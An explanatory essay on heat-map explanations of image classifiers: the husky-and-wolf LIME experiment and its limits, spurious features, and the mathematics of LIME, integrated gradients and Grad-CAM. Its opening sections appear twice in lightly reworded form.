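# Heat maps that highlight the background: the husky, the snow and the debugging of image classifiers

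## The husky and wolf experiment and the argument drawn from it

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a photograph and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "wolf" or "husky". It receives the photograph as a grid of numbers and computes a score for every label. The scores usually lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so one can read them roughly as probabilities (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021, *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification*). Instead of writing the rule for computing the scores by hand, engineers gather photographs that already have the right label (the training images), and an automatic procedure adjusts numerical weights inside the program until its answers agree with those labels.

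A classifier can memorise its training images, so engineers keep part of the collection out of training and measure the share of these held-out images that it gets right, called the held-out accuracy. This measure is limited because the held-out images come from the same collection as the training images and have the same peculiarities. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a toy example, a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the location of a shape was correlated with whether it was a star or a moon. The network did very well on new pictures of the same sort, but dropped to random guessing once the experimenters controlled for location. Classifying by shape and classifying by location fit the training pictures equally well, so nothing in those pictures singled out shape as the rule the makers wanted.

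Real data can have the same defect. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a program that sorted old newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was 94% accurate on held-out messages but 57.3% accurate, not far above chance, on web pages about the same subjects that they had collected separately. One cause was the word "Posting", part of the message header, which appeared in 22% of the training messages. Of those messages, 99% belonged to the atheism group.

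A spurious feature occurs with a label in the training data but has no stable connection with what the label means. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a hospital's tag on an X-ray of a hand. The tag has no clinical bearing on the patient's age, but if one age group's X-rays all carry it, a program can use it to guess the age. In animal photographs, the obvious candidates for spurious features are in the background, meaning everything in the picture that is not the animal.

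Heat maps are meant to show which parts of an image a classifier depends on. An attribution method scores each pixel or region for its part in the classifier's output, and the heat map lays those scores over the photograph, often as colours from blue (low) to red (high). The well-known husky picture is simpler. It leaves patches of the snowy background visible and greys out the rest, including the husky, which the classifier had labelled a wolf.

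### How Ribeiro and colleagues made the picture

The picture and the newsgroup example come from the same paper, in which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, an attribution method that hides parts of an image at random and records how the output changes. They needed a bad classifier to test whether such heat maps help people spot one.

They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. To turn each photograph into numbers, they used the early layers of Inception, a neural network that Google had already trained to recognise objects, up to the first max-pooling layer. The early layers respond to edges, colours and small textures, and a max-pooling layer keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood. The only part they trained on the photographs was a logistic regression, a very simple classifier that multiplies each number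 by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

Each of these training choices probably made the classifier more likely to rely on snow. The training set contained no counterexample to the link between snow and wolves. Each photograph supplied far more numbers than there were photographs, so many rules would have fitted all 20 perfectly. Early-layer features also detect a bright expanse well but the shape of a muzzle poorly. The paper does not report varying these choices, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

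The researchers then ran the classifier on 60 more photographs. It predicted "Wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image, and "Husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. They write that they "trained this bad classifier intentionally".

Twenty-seven graduate students took part in the human part of the experiment, all of whom had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions but no maps. Eight predictions were right. In the other two, the classifier had called a wolf without snow a husky and a husky on snow a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the two animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with the maps and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the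 answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow, the background or something equivalent.

Before the maps, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier; afterwards 3 did. The number who named snow rose from 12 to 25.

At least one study has reconstructed the machine half of the experiment, without human participants. *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME* (van Busschbach, 2023), a bachelor's thesis at Utrecht University, used new photographs from Google Images because the originals were not available, and raw pixel colours in place of the Inception features. There were again 20 training photographs, with snow under every wolf and under no husky, and the 10 test photographs had the same bias. The classifier got 7 of the 10 right, so it had not learned to classify reliably by snow, even though snow separated the two groups. For a wolf on snow, LIME's map marked snowy patches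 and the wolf's brown leg, which van Busschbach attributes to most of the training wolves having part of their body in that spot. For a husky on snow, which the classifier called a wolf, the map again marked snow. For a husky without snow, it marked nothing, because LIME tested the classifier by painting patches grey, which never added snow and so never changed the classifier's answer. Van Busschbach concludes that the reconstruction showed the bias, with reservations about the method's stability. That seems fair, since two of the three maps marked snow.

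### What the before-and-after numbers can bear

The rule "snow means wolf" accounts for all ten of the classifier's outputs on the photographs shown to the students. The two mistakes make the rule easy to spot, because each animal got the label that matched its background. This is presumably how 12 students named snow without seeing a heat map. An engineer with a held-out set would often have less to go on. If the ten photographs had been drawn in the same way as the training photographs, none would have shown a husky on snow or a wolf off it, and the classifier might well have scored ten out of ten, leaving the students no mistakes to explain.

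There was also no control group. The same students saw the same photographs twice, the second time with maps that showed patches of snow. Some might have thought of snow just by looking again. Others might have guessed that researchers who add a picture and repeat the question expect a new answer. These effects are unlikely to explain the whole rise from 12 to 25, but without a group that saw the photographs twice without maps, nobody can tell how much of the rise the maps caused. In a later study, Adebayo and colleagues included a condition in which people saw only the predictions, and they told only one of two randomly assigned groups about possible spurious signals.

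Chance is a smaller worry, at least for the snow answers. The paper reports only totals, without a significance test, so we can't tell which students changed their answers. But the totals imply that at most two students dropped snow from their answer, in which case fifteen added it. Even then, an exact sign test on the students who changed gives a probability of only about 0.2% that a split at least this uneven would arise by chance. The evidence for a drop in trust is weaker. The same test gives about 1.6% if seven students lost trust and none gained it, and about 9% if ten lost it and three gained it. The paper describes the sample as small.

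Two more features of the design make the result weaker than it looks in a talk. First, a student who wrote only "the background" counted as having found the snow. Second, the experiment tested only a bad classifier. Seventeen of the 27 students already distrusted it before they saw a map, which is reasonable when two answers out of ten are wrong, and the maps reduced the number who trusted it from ten to three. Nobody measured whether maps of a good classifier would also have lowered trust.

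I think most readers would agree that the experiment still supports a modest but useful conclusion. Trained people who had several guesses about a classifier became much surer of the right one after they saw the maps.

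## The husky and wolf experiment and the argument drawn from it

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a photograph and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "wolf" or "husky". It receives the photograph as a grid of numbers and computes a score for every label. The scores usually lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so they can be read roughly as probabilities (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021, *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification*). Engineers gather photographs that are already correctly labelled (the training images), and an automatic procedure adjusts numerical weights inside the program until its outputs match those labels, so no programmer writes the rule that turns the grid into scores.

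A classifier that labels its training images correctly may simply have memorised them. Engineers therefore keep part of the collection out of training and measure the classifier's held-out accuracy, the share of these images it gets right. This measure has a weakness, because the held-out images come from the same collection as the training images and have the same peculiarities. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a small neural network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, a shape's position was correlated with whether it was a star or a moon. The network did very well on new pictures of the same sort, but fell to random guessing once the experimenters controlled for position. Classifying by shape and classifying by position fit the training pictures equally well, so nothing in those pictures indicated which rule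 the makers wanted.

Real data can have the same defect. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a program that sorted old newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It correctly classified 94% of held-out messages but only 57.3% of the web pages they had separately collected on the same two subjects, which is not far above chance. This was partly because the program relied on the word "Posting", part of the message header, which appeared in 22% of the training messages; 99% of those were in the atheism group.

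A spurious feature occurs with a label in the training data but has no stable connection with what the label means. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, give the example of a hospital's tag on an X-ray of a hand. The tag has no clinical bearing on the patient's age, but if all the X-rays from one age group carry it, a program can use it to guess the age. In animal photographs, the obvious candidates for spurious features are in the background, meaning everything in the picture except the animal.

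Engineers use heat maps to show this kind of dependence. An attribution method scores each pixel or region of an image for its contribution to the classifier's output, and the heat map overlays those scores on the photograph, often as colours from blue (low) to red (high). The well-known husky picture is simpler. It leaves patches of the snowy background visible and greys out the rest, including the husky, which the classifier had labelled a wolf.

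### How Ribeiro and colleagues made the picture

The picture comes from the same paper as the newsgroup example. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote it to introduce LIME, an attribution method that hides parts of an image at random and records how the output changes. They needed a bad classifier to test whether such maps help people catch one.

The researchers picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They processed these photographs with the early layers of Inception, a neural network that Google had already trained to recognise objects, and did not train it further. Such a network processes an image in a long series of layers, and the early ones respond to edges, colours and small textures. The researchers used the layers up to the first max-pooling layer, which keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood of the image. They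 used the numbers from this layer to represent each photograph and fitted a logistic regression to them. Logistic regression is one of the simplest classifiers. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

Each of these choices probably favoured a rule based on snow. The training set contained no wolf without snow and no husky with it. The classifier received far more numbers per photograph than there were photographs, so many rules would have fitted all 20 perfectly. Early-layer features are also much better for detecting a bright expanse than the shape of a muzzle. The paper does not report varying these choices, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

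The classifier then labelled 60 further photographs. It predicted "Wolf" if there was snow, or just a light background at the bottom, and "Husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. The paper states that the fault was deliberate: "We trained this bad classifier intentionally".

The researchers recruited 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. The students first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers but no heat maps. The classifier was right on eight, but it called a wolf without snow a husky and a husky on snow a wolf. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the two animals apart. The students then saw the same photographs with the maps and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and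 decided by majority whether each student had named snow, the background or something equivalent.

Before the maps, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier; afterwards 3 did. The number who named snow rose from 12 to 25.

Seven years later van Busschbach (2023), in *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME*, rebuilt the machine half of the experiment for a bachelor's thesis at Utrecht University. The original photographs were not available, so van Busschbach collected new ones from Google Images, and used raw pixel colours instead of the Inception features. There were again 20 training photographs, with snow under every wolf and under no husky, plus 10 test photographs with the same bias. The classifier got 7 of the 10 right, so it had not simply learned to classify by snow, even though snow separated the two groups. For a wolf on snow, the map marked snowy patches and also the wolf's brown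 leg, probably because most of the training wolves had some part of their body in that spot. For a husky on snow, which the classifier called a wolf, the map again marked mainly snow. For a husky without snow it marked nothing, because LIME tested the classifier by painting patches grey, which never adds snow, so the classifier's answer never changed. Van Busschbach considers the reconstruction successful in showing the bias, but has reservations about the method's stability.

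### What the before-and-after numbers can bear

The ten photographs were enough to reveal the classifier's rule. "Snow means wolf" accounts for all ten outputs, including the two mistakes, in which each animal got the label that matched its background. This is presumably how 12 students named snow without seeing a heat map. An engineer with a held-out set would often have less to go on. If the ten photographs had been selected in the same way as the training photographs, they would have included no husky on snow and no wolf off it, the classifier might well have scored ten out of ten, and the students would have had no mistakes to explain.

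The experiment also had no control group. The same students saw the same photographs twice, the second time with added pictures showing patches of snow. Some might have thought of snow just by looking again, and others might have guessed that researchers who add a picture and repeat the question expect a new answer. These effects are unlikely to explain the whole rise from 12 to 25, but without a group that saw the photographs twice without the maps, nobody can tell how much of the rise the maps caused. A later user study by Adebayo and colleagues included a condition in which people saw the classifier's predictions but no explanation.

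Chance is a smaller worry, at least for the snow answers. The paper reports only totals, with no significance test. The totals don't show which students changed their answers, but they limit how many could have. At most two students can have dropped snow from their answer, in which case fifteen added it. Even in this least favourable case, an exact sign test on the students who changed gives a probability of only about 0.2% for such a pattern arising by chance. The evidence for a drop in trust is weaker. If seven students lost trust and nobody gained it, the corresponding probability is about 1.6%; if ten lost it and three gained it, about 9%. The paper itself describes the sample as small.

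The scoring was also lenient, since a student who wrote only "the background" counted as having found the snow. Seventeen of the 27 students already distrusted the bad classifier before they saw a map, which is reasonable when two answers out of ten are wrong. The experiment included no good classifier, so nobody measured whether maps of one would also have lowered trust.

The best-supported effect is narrower. The maps seem to have helped trained people choose among guesses that many of them already had. According to the paper, the students who mentioned snow before seeing the maps were also speculating about other patterns, and afterwards they were much more certain that snow was the deciding one.

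### From planted fault to discovery

Several later papers don't mention that the experimenters planted the fault. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the experiment among its "Clever Hans" predictors, named after a horse that supposedly could count around 1900. It says the 2016 paper showed that "current deep neural networks" separate wolves from huskies mainly by the presence of snow. Ayyar and colleagues present the result as a finding about "the trained network" and the classes in a dataset, then go straight on to the ethical and reliability concerns that such limitations raise for deployed systems. But the dataset was 20 photographs that the experimenters had chosen to produce this result, and the part that learned to tell wolves from huskies was a logistic regression. Even van Busschbach, who rebuilt the experiment, describes the original features as coming from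 the network's first "soft-max" layer. They came from near the start of the network, whereas a soft-max is normally the last step of a classifier, where scores become probabilities.

The original authors are partly responsible for the misunderstanding. Their discussion of the results refers to snow as something "the neural network was using". Singh also told the story with more suspense in his talks. The University of California, Irvine, reported on one in which a student of his had made a wolf and dog classifier in a few hours "that seemed to work—at first". Singh's slides, *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions*, show "Only 1 mistake!" before revealing the snow detector. This is harmless in a lecture, but an audience could easily leave believing that somebody had been fooled. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on AI folklore, cites a 2017 blog post that made the same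 mistake and compares it with a much older story, in which a military network learns to recognise the weather instead of tanks. The essay's author looked for a source for the tank story and concluded that it probably never happened. The husky experiment did happen, although the story of somebody discovering the flaw is a legend.

Researchers who plant a fault know what a correct map should show, so the experiment is a good test of whether people can read the map. It provides no evidence about how often ordinary training produces such faults, or whether anyone would have noticed this one.

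*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) examines how a ResNet-50, a widely used image network that nobody had deliberately biased, separates Siberian huskies from Alaskan malamutes, a very similar breed. Grass and the tops of human heads were among the visual patterns that mattered. When the researchers pasted a person into the lower right of sixty images, the average score for "husky" dropped from 0.377 to 0.265, the same as the score for "malamute". A blank patch lowered it only to 0.342. A network can therefore learn to depend on the surroundings without anyone intending it to. The dependence here was only partial, whereas in the 2016 classifier the background determined the answer.

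### The argument in six premises

People usually show the husky picture to support a general inference, rather than a point about 20 photographs. They reason that because the map highlights the snow, the classifier is faulty and its makers can now repair it. Adebayo and colleagues observe that such demonstrations suggest these explanations are effective for finding spurious features, which conflicts with user studies in which practitioners struggled to find them. The inference needs six premises if it is to apply to everyone who might look at such a map.

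1. The map marks what the classifier used. The technical word for this is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the output in fact depends on. In the husky case the authors had independent grounds for believing the map, since they had chosen the training photographs and watched the classifier follow the snow on 60 others. Someone with an unfamiliar classifier has only the map.

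2. The viewer reads the marked region rightly. The students wrote "snow", and the evaluators counted that as correct. The authors' own description of the rule is looser: snow, or a light background at the bottom. A patch of snow is also a patch of white, and the map marks the same pixels either way.

3. Reliance on the marked region is an error. With a collection built so that snow and wolf coincide, nobody would argue. In collections that nobody has rigged, people can and do disagree about which background features count as spurious.

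4. Maps would reveal the error to someone who did not suspect it. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* makes a strong claim here, that in the extreme case an explanation exposes a classifier's misbehaviour from a single test image. The husky experiment barely touches the question. Its authors knew about the snow because they had put it there, and its participants had just seen two revealing mistakes and had to explain how the algorithm worked.

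5. Knowing the error allows repair. Ribeiro and colleagues write that explanations help to identify what needs doing, such as removing leaked data or changing the training set. Their evidence comes from the newsgroup messages, where crowd workers marked suspicious words for deletion and the retrained classifiers did better on the separate web pages. One can strike a word from a list. Snow in a photograph is harder to strike out, and nobody in the paper repaired the husky classifier. Ayyar and colleagues go to the other extreme: methods that see only inputs and outputs cannot show which layers or filters cause a wrong association, and so, they conclude, cannot be used to improve the network. That seems too strong, because an engineer can collect wolves without snow and retrain without knowing anything about filters.

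6. What serves the engineer also serves the user. An engineer builds or checks the classifier and can change its data or its training. A user acts on the output, or has to live with it, and can change neither. The 2016 paper addresses both, and its opening illustration is a doctor who sees which symptoms counted towards a prediction of flu and decides whether to believe it. But the 27 participants were students of machine learning, whom the authors recruited because the task requires some familiarity with spurious correlations, and whether an algorithm will work well in the real world is a question for someone who is about to deploy it. Singh's talk does have a user in it, a person who wants to adopt a dog from a photograph and would rather not take home a wolf. The experiment had nobody in that position.

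## How a heat map is computed

Attribution methods compute the scores behind a heat map in different ways. LIME, the method behind the husky picture, fits a simple formula to the classifier's scores for altered copies of the photograph, and needs no access to the classifier's internals. Gradient methods need that access to calculate how the classifier's score would respond to a small change in each pixel. Because the methods measure different quantities, two correctly computed maps for the same photograph and classifier can disagree.

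### LIME step by step

LIME produces a map for one label on one photograph, such as the label "wolf" on a picture of a husky in snow. In the version that Ribeiro and colleagues published, the steps are these:

1. A segmentation program cuts the photograph into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. LIME makes altered copies of the photograph, each with a random selection of superpixels painted grey.
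3. The classifier computes its "wolf" score for every copy.
4. Each copy receives a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. LIME fits a linear model that predicts the score from which superpixels are visible, using only a few of them.
6. The map shows the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients and greys out the rest.

The mathematics is in steps 4 and 5. Let $x$ be the original photograph and $z$ an altered copy. LIME also describes each copy by a list $z'$ of ones and zeros, with a one for every superpixel that is still visible. The classifier's score for the copy is $f(z)$. The linear model is $g(z') = w_g \cdot z'$, where $w_g$ holds one coefficient per superpixel, so $g$ adds up the coefficients of the visible ones. LIME looks for

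$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $G$ is the set of all such linear models, and "arg min" picks out the one that makes the sum to its right as small as possible. That model, $\xi(x)$, is the explanation. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. It is zero if at most $K$ coefficients differ from zero and infinite otherwise, so it works as a strict limit of $K$ superpixels. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ reproduces the classifier's scores:

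$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z' \in \mathcal{Z}} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

$\mathcal{Z}$ is the collection of altered copies. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight of a copy, which an exponential kernel computes from its distance to the original:

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

$D$ measures the distance between two pictures, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows. An unaltered copy has weight 1, a copy at distance $\sigma$ has weight 0.37, and a copy at distance $2\sigma$ has weight less than 0.02.

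Trying every possible set of $K$ superpixels would take too long. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore choose the $K$ superpixels with Lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, and then fit their weights by ordinary least squares. Explaining one output of the Inception network took them around ten minutes.

The map depends on the label as well as the photograph. For a picture that combined a dog and a guitar, Inception's three highest scores were 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador", and LIME produced a separate map for each label. The guitar was acoustic, but the map for "electric guitar" highlighted its fretboard, which makes the mistake seem reasonable.

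*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes several ways in which the LIME software that most people run differs from the original LIME paper. By default, the software makes 1,000 copies of the image and hides each superpixel in a copy with probability one half. It fills a hidden superpixel with that superpixel's average colour instead of grey. It fits the linear model by ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero, and users usually display the top five superpixels.

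Tossing a coin for each superpixel practically never produces a nearly intact copy of the photograph. With 72 superpixels, the number in one of Garreau and Mardaoui's illustrations, about 95% of copies have between 28 and 44 superpixels hidden. The original method produces some nearly intact copies because it first draws at random how many superpixels to keep. With coin tosses, there are practically no such copies for the kernel to give extra weight to. The L in LIME stands for "local", but with these settings the linear model mostly describes how the classifier behaves on half-hidden photographs.

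### One map for two different classifiers

Suppose a photograph has only two superpixels, a patch of snow and the outline of an animal. Each can be visible or hidden, so there are four possible copies, which we assume LIME weights equally. Model A outputs a "wolf" score of 0.9 if both superpixels are visible and 0.2 otherwise. Model B starts at 0.2 and adds 0.35 for each visible superpixel.

| Visible patches | Model A | Linear fit to A | Model B | Linear fit to B |
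|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Snow only | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Outline only | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.725 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With equal weights and a constant term in the linear model, the coefficient for snow is the average score with snow visible minus the average score with snow hidden. For Model A this is 0.55 − 0.2 = 0.35. For Model B it is 0.725 − 0.375 = 0.35. Each model's score depends on the outline in the same way as on the snow, so the outline's coefficient is also 0.35 in both.

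The two maps are therefore identical. But on snow alone, Model A outputs 0.2, the same as with no input, while Model B outputs 0.55. So the map doesn't show whether an empty snowfield would raise the "wolf" score.

The errors of the fit still distinguish the two models. The linear model reproduces Model B exactly, but its output differs from Model A's by 0.175 on every copy. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that one can use the altered copies to estimate how well the linear model fits and show the user that estimate, which a picture of highlighted patches leaves out.

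Weighting the copies unequally only partly separates the two models. The software's default kernel gives almost no weight to the copy with both patches hidden, and the coefficients rise to about 0.7 each for Model A but stay at 0.35 for Model B. A map that shows the top patches without their coefficients would look the same as before.

### What LIME's coefficients converge to

LIME's copies are random, so its coefficients vary from run to run. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that as the number of copies grows, the coefficients settle on fixed values, for which they derived a formula. It becomes simple if the kernel is so wide that all copies count equally:

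$$\beta_j = 2\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x)]\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is an altered copy, $\beta_j$ is the coefficient of superpixel $j$, and $z_j = 1$ when that superpixel is visible. The first term in the brackets is the average score over copies that show superpixel $j$, and the second is the average over all copies. For the snow in Model A, the formula gives 2 × (0.55 − 0.375) = 0.35, which agrees with the direct calculation.

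They also worked out what LIME does with classifiers simple enough for the right answer to be obvious. One is a shape detector for grey-scale pictures, which outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the whole shape lies inside one superpixel and hidden superpixels turn black, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and the others get 0. If the shape extends over $p$ superpixels, each of them gets roughly $1/2^{p-1}$, even if it contains only a sliver of the shape. That is about a half each for two superpixels and a sixteenth each for five. Model A is such a detector with $p = 2$ and a rise of 0.7 instead of 1.

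Garreau and Mardaoui find this reassuring, since LIME marks the relevant superpixels and no others. But it also means the segmentation can change the ranking. For example, a classifier might add 0.95 to its score if an animal's complete outline is visible and 0.05 if there is snow. If the segmentation program cuts the outline into eight superpixels and leaves the snow in one, the formula gives each piece of the outline about 0.007 and the snow 0.05. The snow would rank first on the map, although the outline adds nineteen times as much to the score.

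For a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed number and adds up the results, the coefficient is

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u\,(\xi_u - \bar{\xi}_u)$$

where $J_j$ is the set of pixels in superpixel $j$, $\lambda_u$ is the classifier's multiplier for pixel $u$, $\xi_u$ is the pixel's original value and $\bar{\xi}_u$ is the value that replaces it. If the replacement resembles the original, the coefficient is close to zero however large the multipliers are. This matters for snow. An even white patch, filled with its own average colour, is still an even white patch. The default fill could therefore hide a dependence on snow, unless the classifier responds to fine texture, which averaging removes. The husky picture came from the version that paints patches grey.

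The theory is less helpful for deciding how many copies are enough. The number that guarantees a stable result grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels and with $e^{4/\nu^2}$, where $\nu$ is the width of the software's kernel. At the default width of 0.25, the second factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷. Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that this bound is poor when there are many superpixels or the kernel is narrow. In their trials on handwritten digits, 1,000 copies already gave coefficients close to the formula. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), an earlier analysis of LIME for linear functions, found that LIME finds meaningful features but can miss important ones if its parameters are poorly chosen.

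### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient map requires no altered copies. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximate the classifier near the photograph $I_0$ by a linear function, $S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b$. $S_c$ is the score for label $c$ before its conversion into a probability, $b$ is a constant, and $w$ is the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes as each pixel value changes:

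$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

A colour pixel has three values of $w$, one each for red, green and blue. The map shows the largest absolute value of the three, so the score of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ is $M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$, where $k$ runs over the colours. A single backward pass through the network, the same kind of calculation that training uses, produces the whole map.

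A high score means that a tiny change to the pixel would change the output a lot, not that the pixel contributed a lot to the current output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the difference with a function of one variable that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the output is 1, entirely because of $x$, but the gradient is zero. Similarly, snow can make a classifier certain of "wolf" and still get a low score, because a little more or less snow no longer changes the output.

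Their remedy, integrated gradients, follows the score along the way from an empty picture to the real one. The empty picture is the baseline, $x'$, usually all black. The method fades in the photograph $x$ from the baseline in small steps, computes the gradient at each step and averages the results. Pixel $i$ then gets

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

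where $F$ is the classifier's output and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the photograph). The scores of all pixels add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. Each score is thus a share of the difference between the output for the photograph and the output for the baseline. In practice 20 to 300 steps bring the sum within 5% of that difference, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check this.

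Because of the factor $x_i - x'_i$, a pixel that has the same value in the photograph and the baseline gets a score of zero, whatever the classifier does with it. Pure white snow is as far as possible from a black baseline, but it would score zero with a white one. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a near-zero score and contains no signal, and they mention that random noise would also qualify. They prefer black partly because it may give cleaner pictures of edges.

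Sundararajan, Taly and Yan derived integrated gradients from axioms, rules that any reasonable attribution should obey, and argued that it is the only method that satisfies them all. Other researchers have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) use other sets of axioms to prove that the method is unique within a class of methods. These results concern how to divide up the change in the model's output from a given baseline, so the engineer still has to choose the baseline.

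Even how the output is divided among the inputs is partly a matter of taste. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of 0 and 0 and an input of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline to the input. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over every order of switching the inputs on, assigns half to each number. The researchers call the choice between them "somewhat subjective".

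Integrated gradients is more similar to LIME than it looks from the formulas. Suppose the two patches in the earlier example fade in gradually, and Model A's score is 0.2 plus 0.7 times the product of their visibilities. If both patches start hidden, integrated gradients assigns 0.35 to each patch in both Model A and Model B, the same values LIME gave with equal weights.

Garreau and Mardaoui tested the relation on real networks. They added up the integrated gradients within each superpixel and compared the top five superpixels with LIME's top five, dividing the number on both lists by the number on at least one. This ratio was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer but 0.35 for Inception V3, which corresponds to two or three shared superpixels out of five. Random choice would give about 0.05.

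### Grad-CAM and its coarse grid

Grad-CAM works on the network's internal features instead of its pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever its pattern occurs. The last convolutional layer has filters for complex patterns, such as parts of objects, and still preserves their rough position. Grad-CAM first calculates how much each feature map matters for label $c$:

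$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

$A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, $y^c$ is the score for the label before its conversion into a probability, and $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. So $\alpha_k^c$ is the average gradient of the score with respect to that feature map. The heat map is the weighted sum of all the feature maps, with negative values set to zero by the function ReLU:

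$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

A cell scores highly if it contains patterns that, on average over the picture, raise the label's score. The method discards evidence against the label. Selvaraju and colleagues justify this by saying that cells with negative scores probably belong to other objects.

For the networks VGG and AlexNet, the grid has only 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of a photograph 224 pixels wide. Software enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph and interpolates between cells, which produces the soft blobs typical of Grad-CAM. Their smooth edges come from the interpolation and do not show where the snow ends and the fur begins. Selvaraju and colleagues concede that their map can locate a cat without making clear why the network chose "tiger cat" specifically. They therefore combine it with a finer gradient map that brings out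 details such as stripes.

### Settings that change the map

A heat map can change even when the classifier does not. In the Utrecht reconstruction of the husky experiment, van Busschbach reran LIME with the same settings but a different random seed, and the marked patches shifted slightly. They also changed with the number of altered copies (1,000, 4,000 or 5,000). Filling the hidden patches with black instead of grey moved the highest coefficients to a different part of the wolf picture. The dependence on snow remained recognisable throughout, but van Busschbach doubts that a subtler bias would have been recognisable.

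Two details of the reconstruction may have made the maps worse than LIME's usual ones. The thesis describes weighting each altered copy by its distance from the original and mentions no kernel. Taken literally, this gives the most heavily altered copies the most influence, whereas LIME is designed to give them the least. The linear model also appears to have been fitted to the classifier's final labels instead of its probabilities. This would explain why every coefficient was exactly zero for the husky without snow, since the label never changed, although the probability very likely did. Ribeiro and colleagues allow either kind of output, so the choice between them is another setting that can turn a map with some marks into a blank one.

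Segmentation required judgement too. The original experiment used the quickshift algorithm, but when van Busschbach tried it, it produced too many superpixels, most of them only a few pixels each. Its replacement, SLIC, lets the user request a number of superpixels. Van Busschbach requested 100 and got 72 for the wolf picture.

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) tested the effects of superpixel count and fill on a larger scale. It compared LIME's maps at 50 and at 150 superpixels for 1,000 photographs. The maps were far more consistent between the two settings when a generative model filled the gaps with plausible scenery than when LIME filled them with grey. The study also recorded the classifier's top label for 100,000 altered copies of 200 photographs. With grey fill, a few labels, such as "jigsaw puzzle" and "maze", were heavily over-represented.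 These labels are sensible for a picture full of grey holes, but they show that LIME was partly measuring how the classifier handles pictures it would never normally receive.

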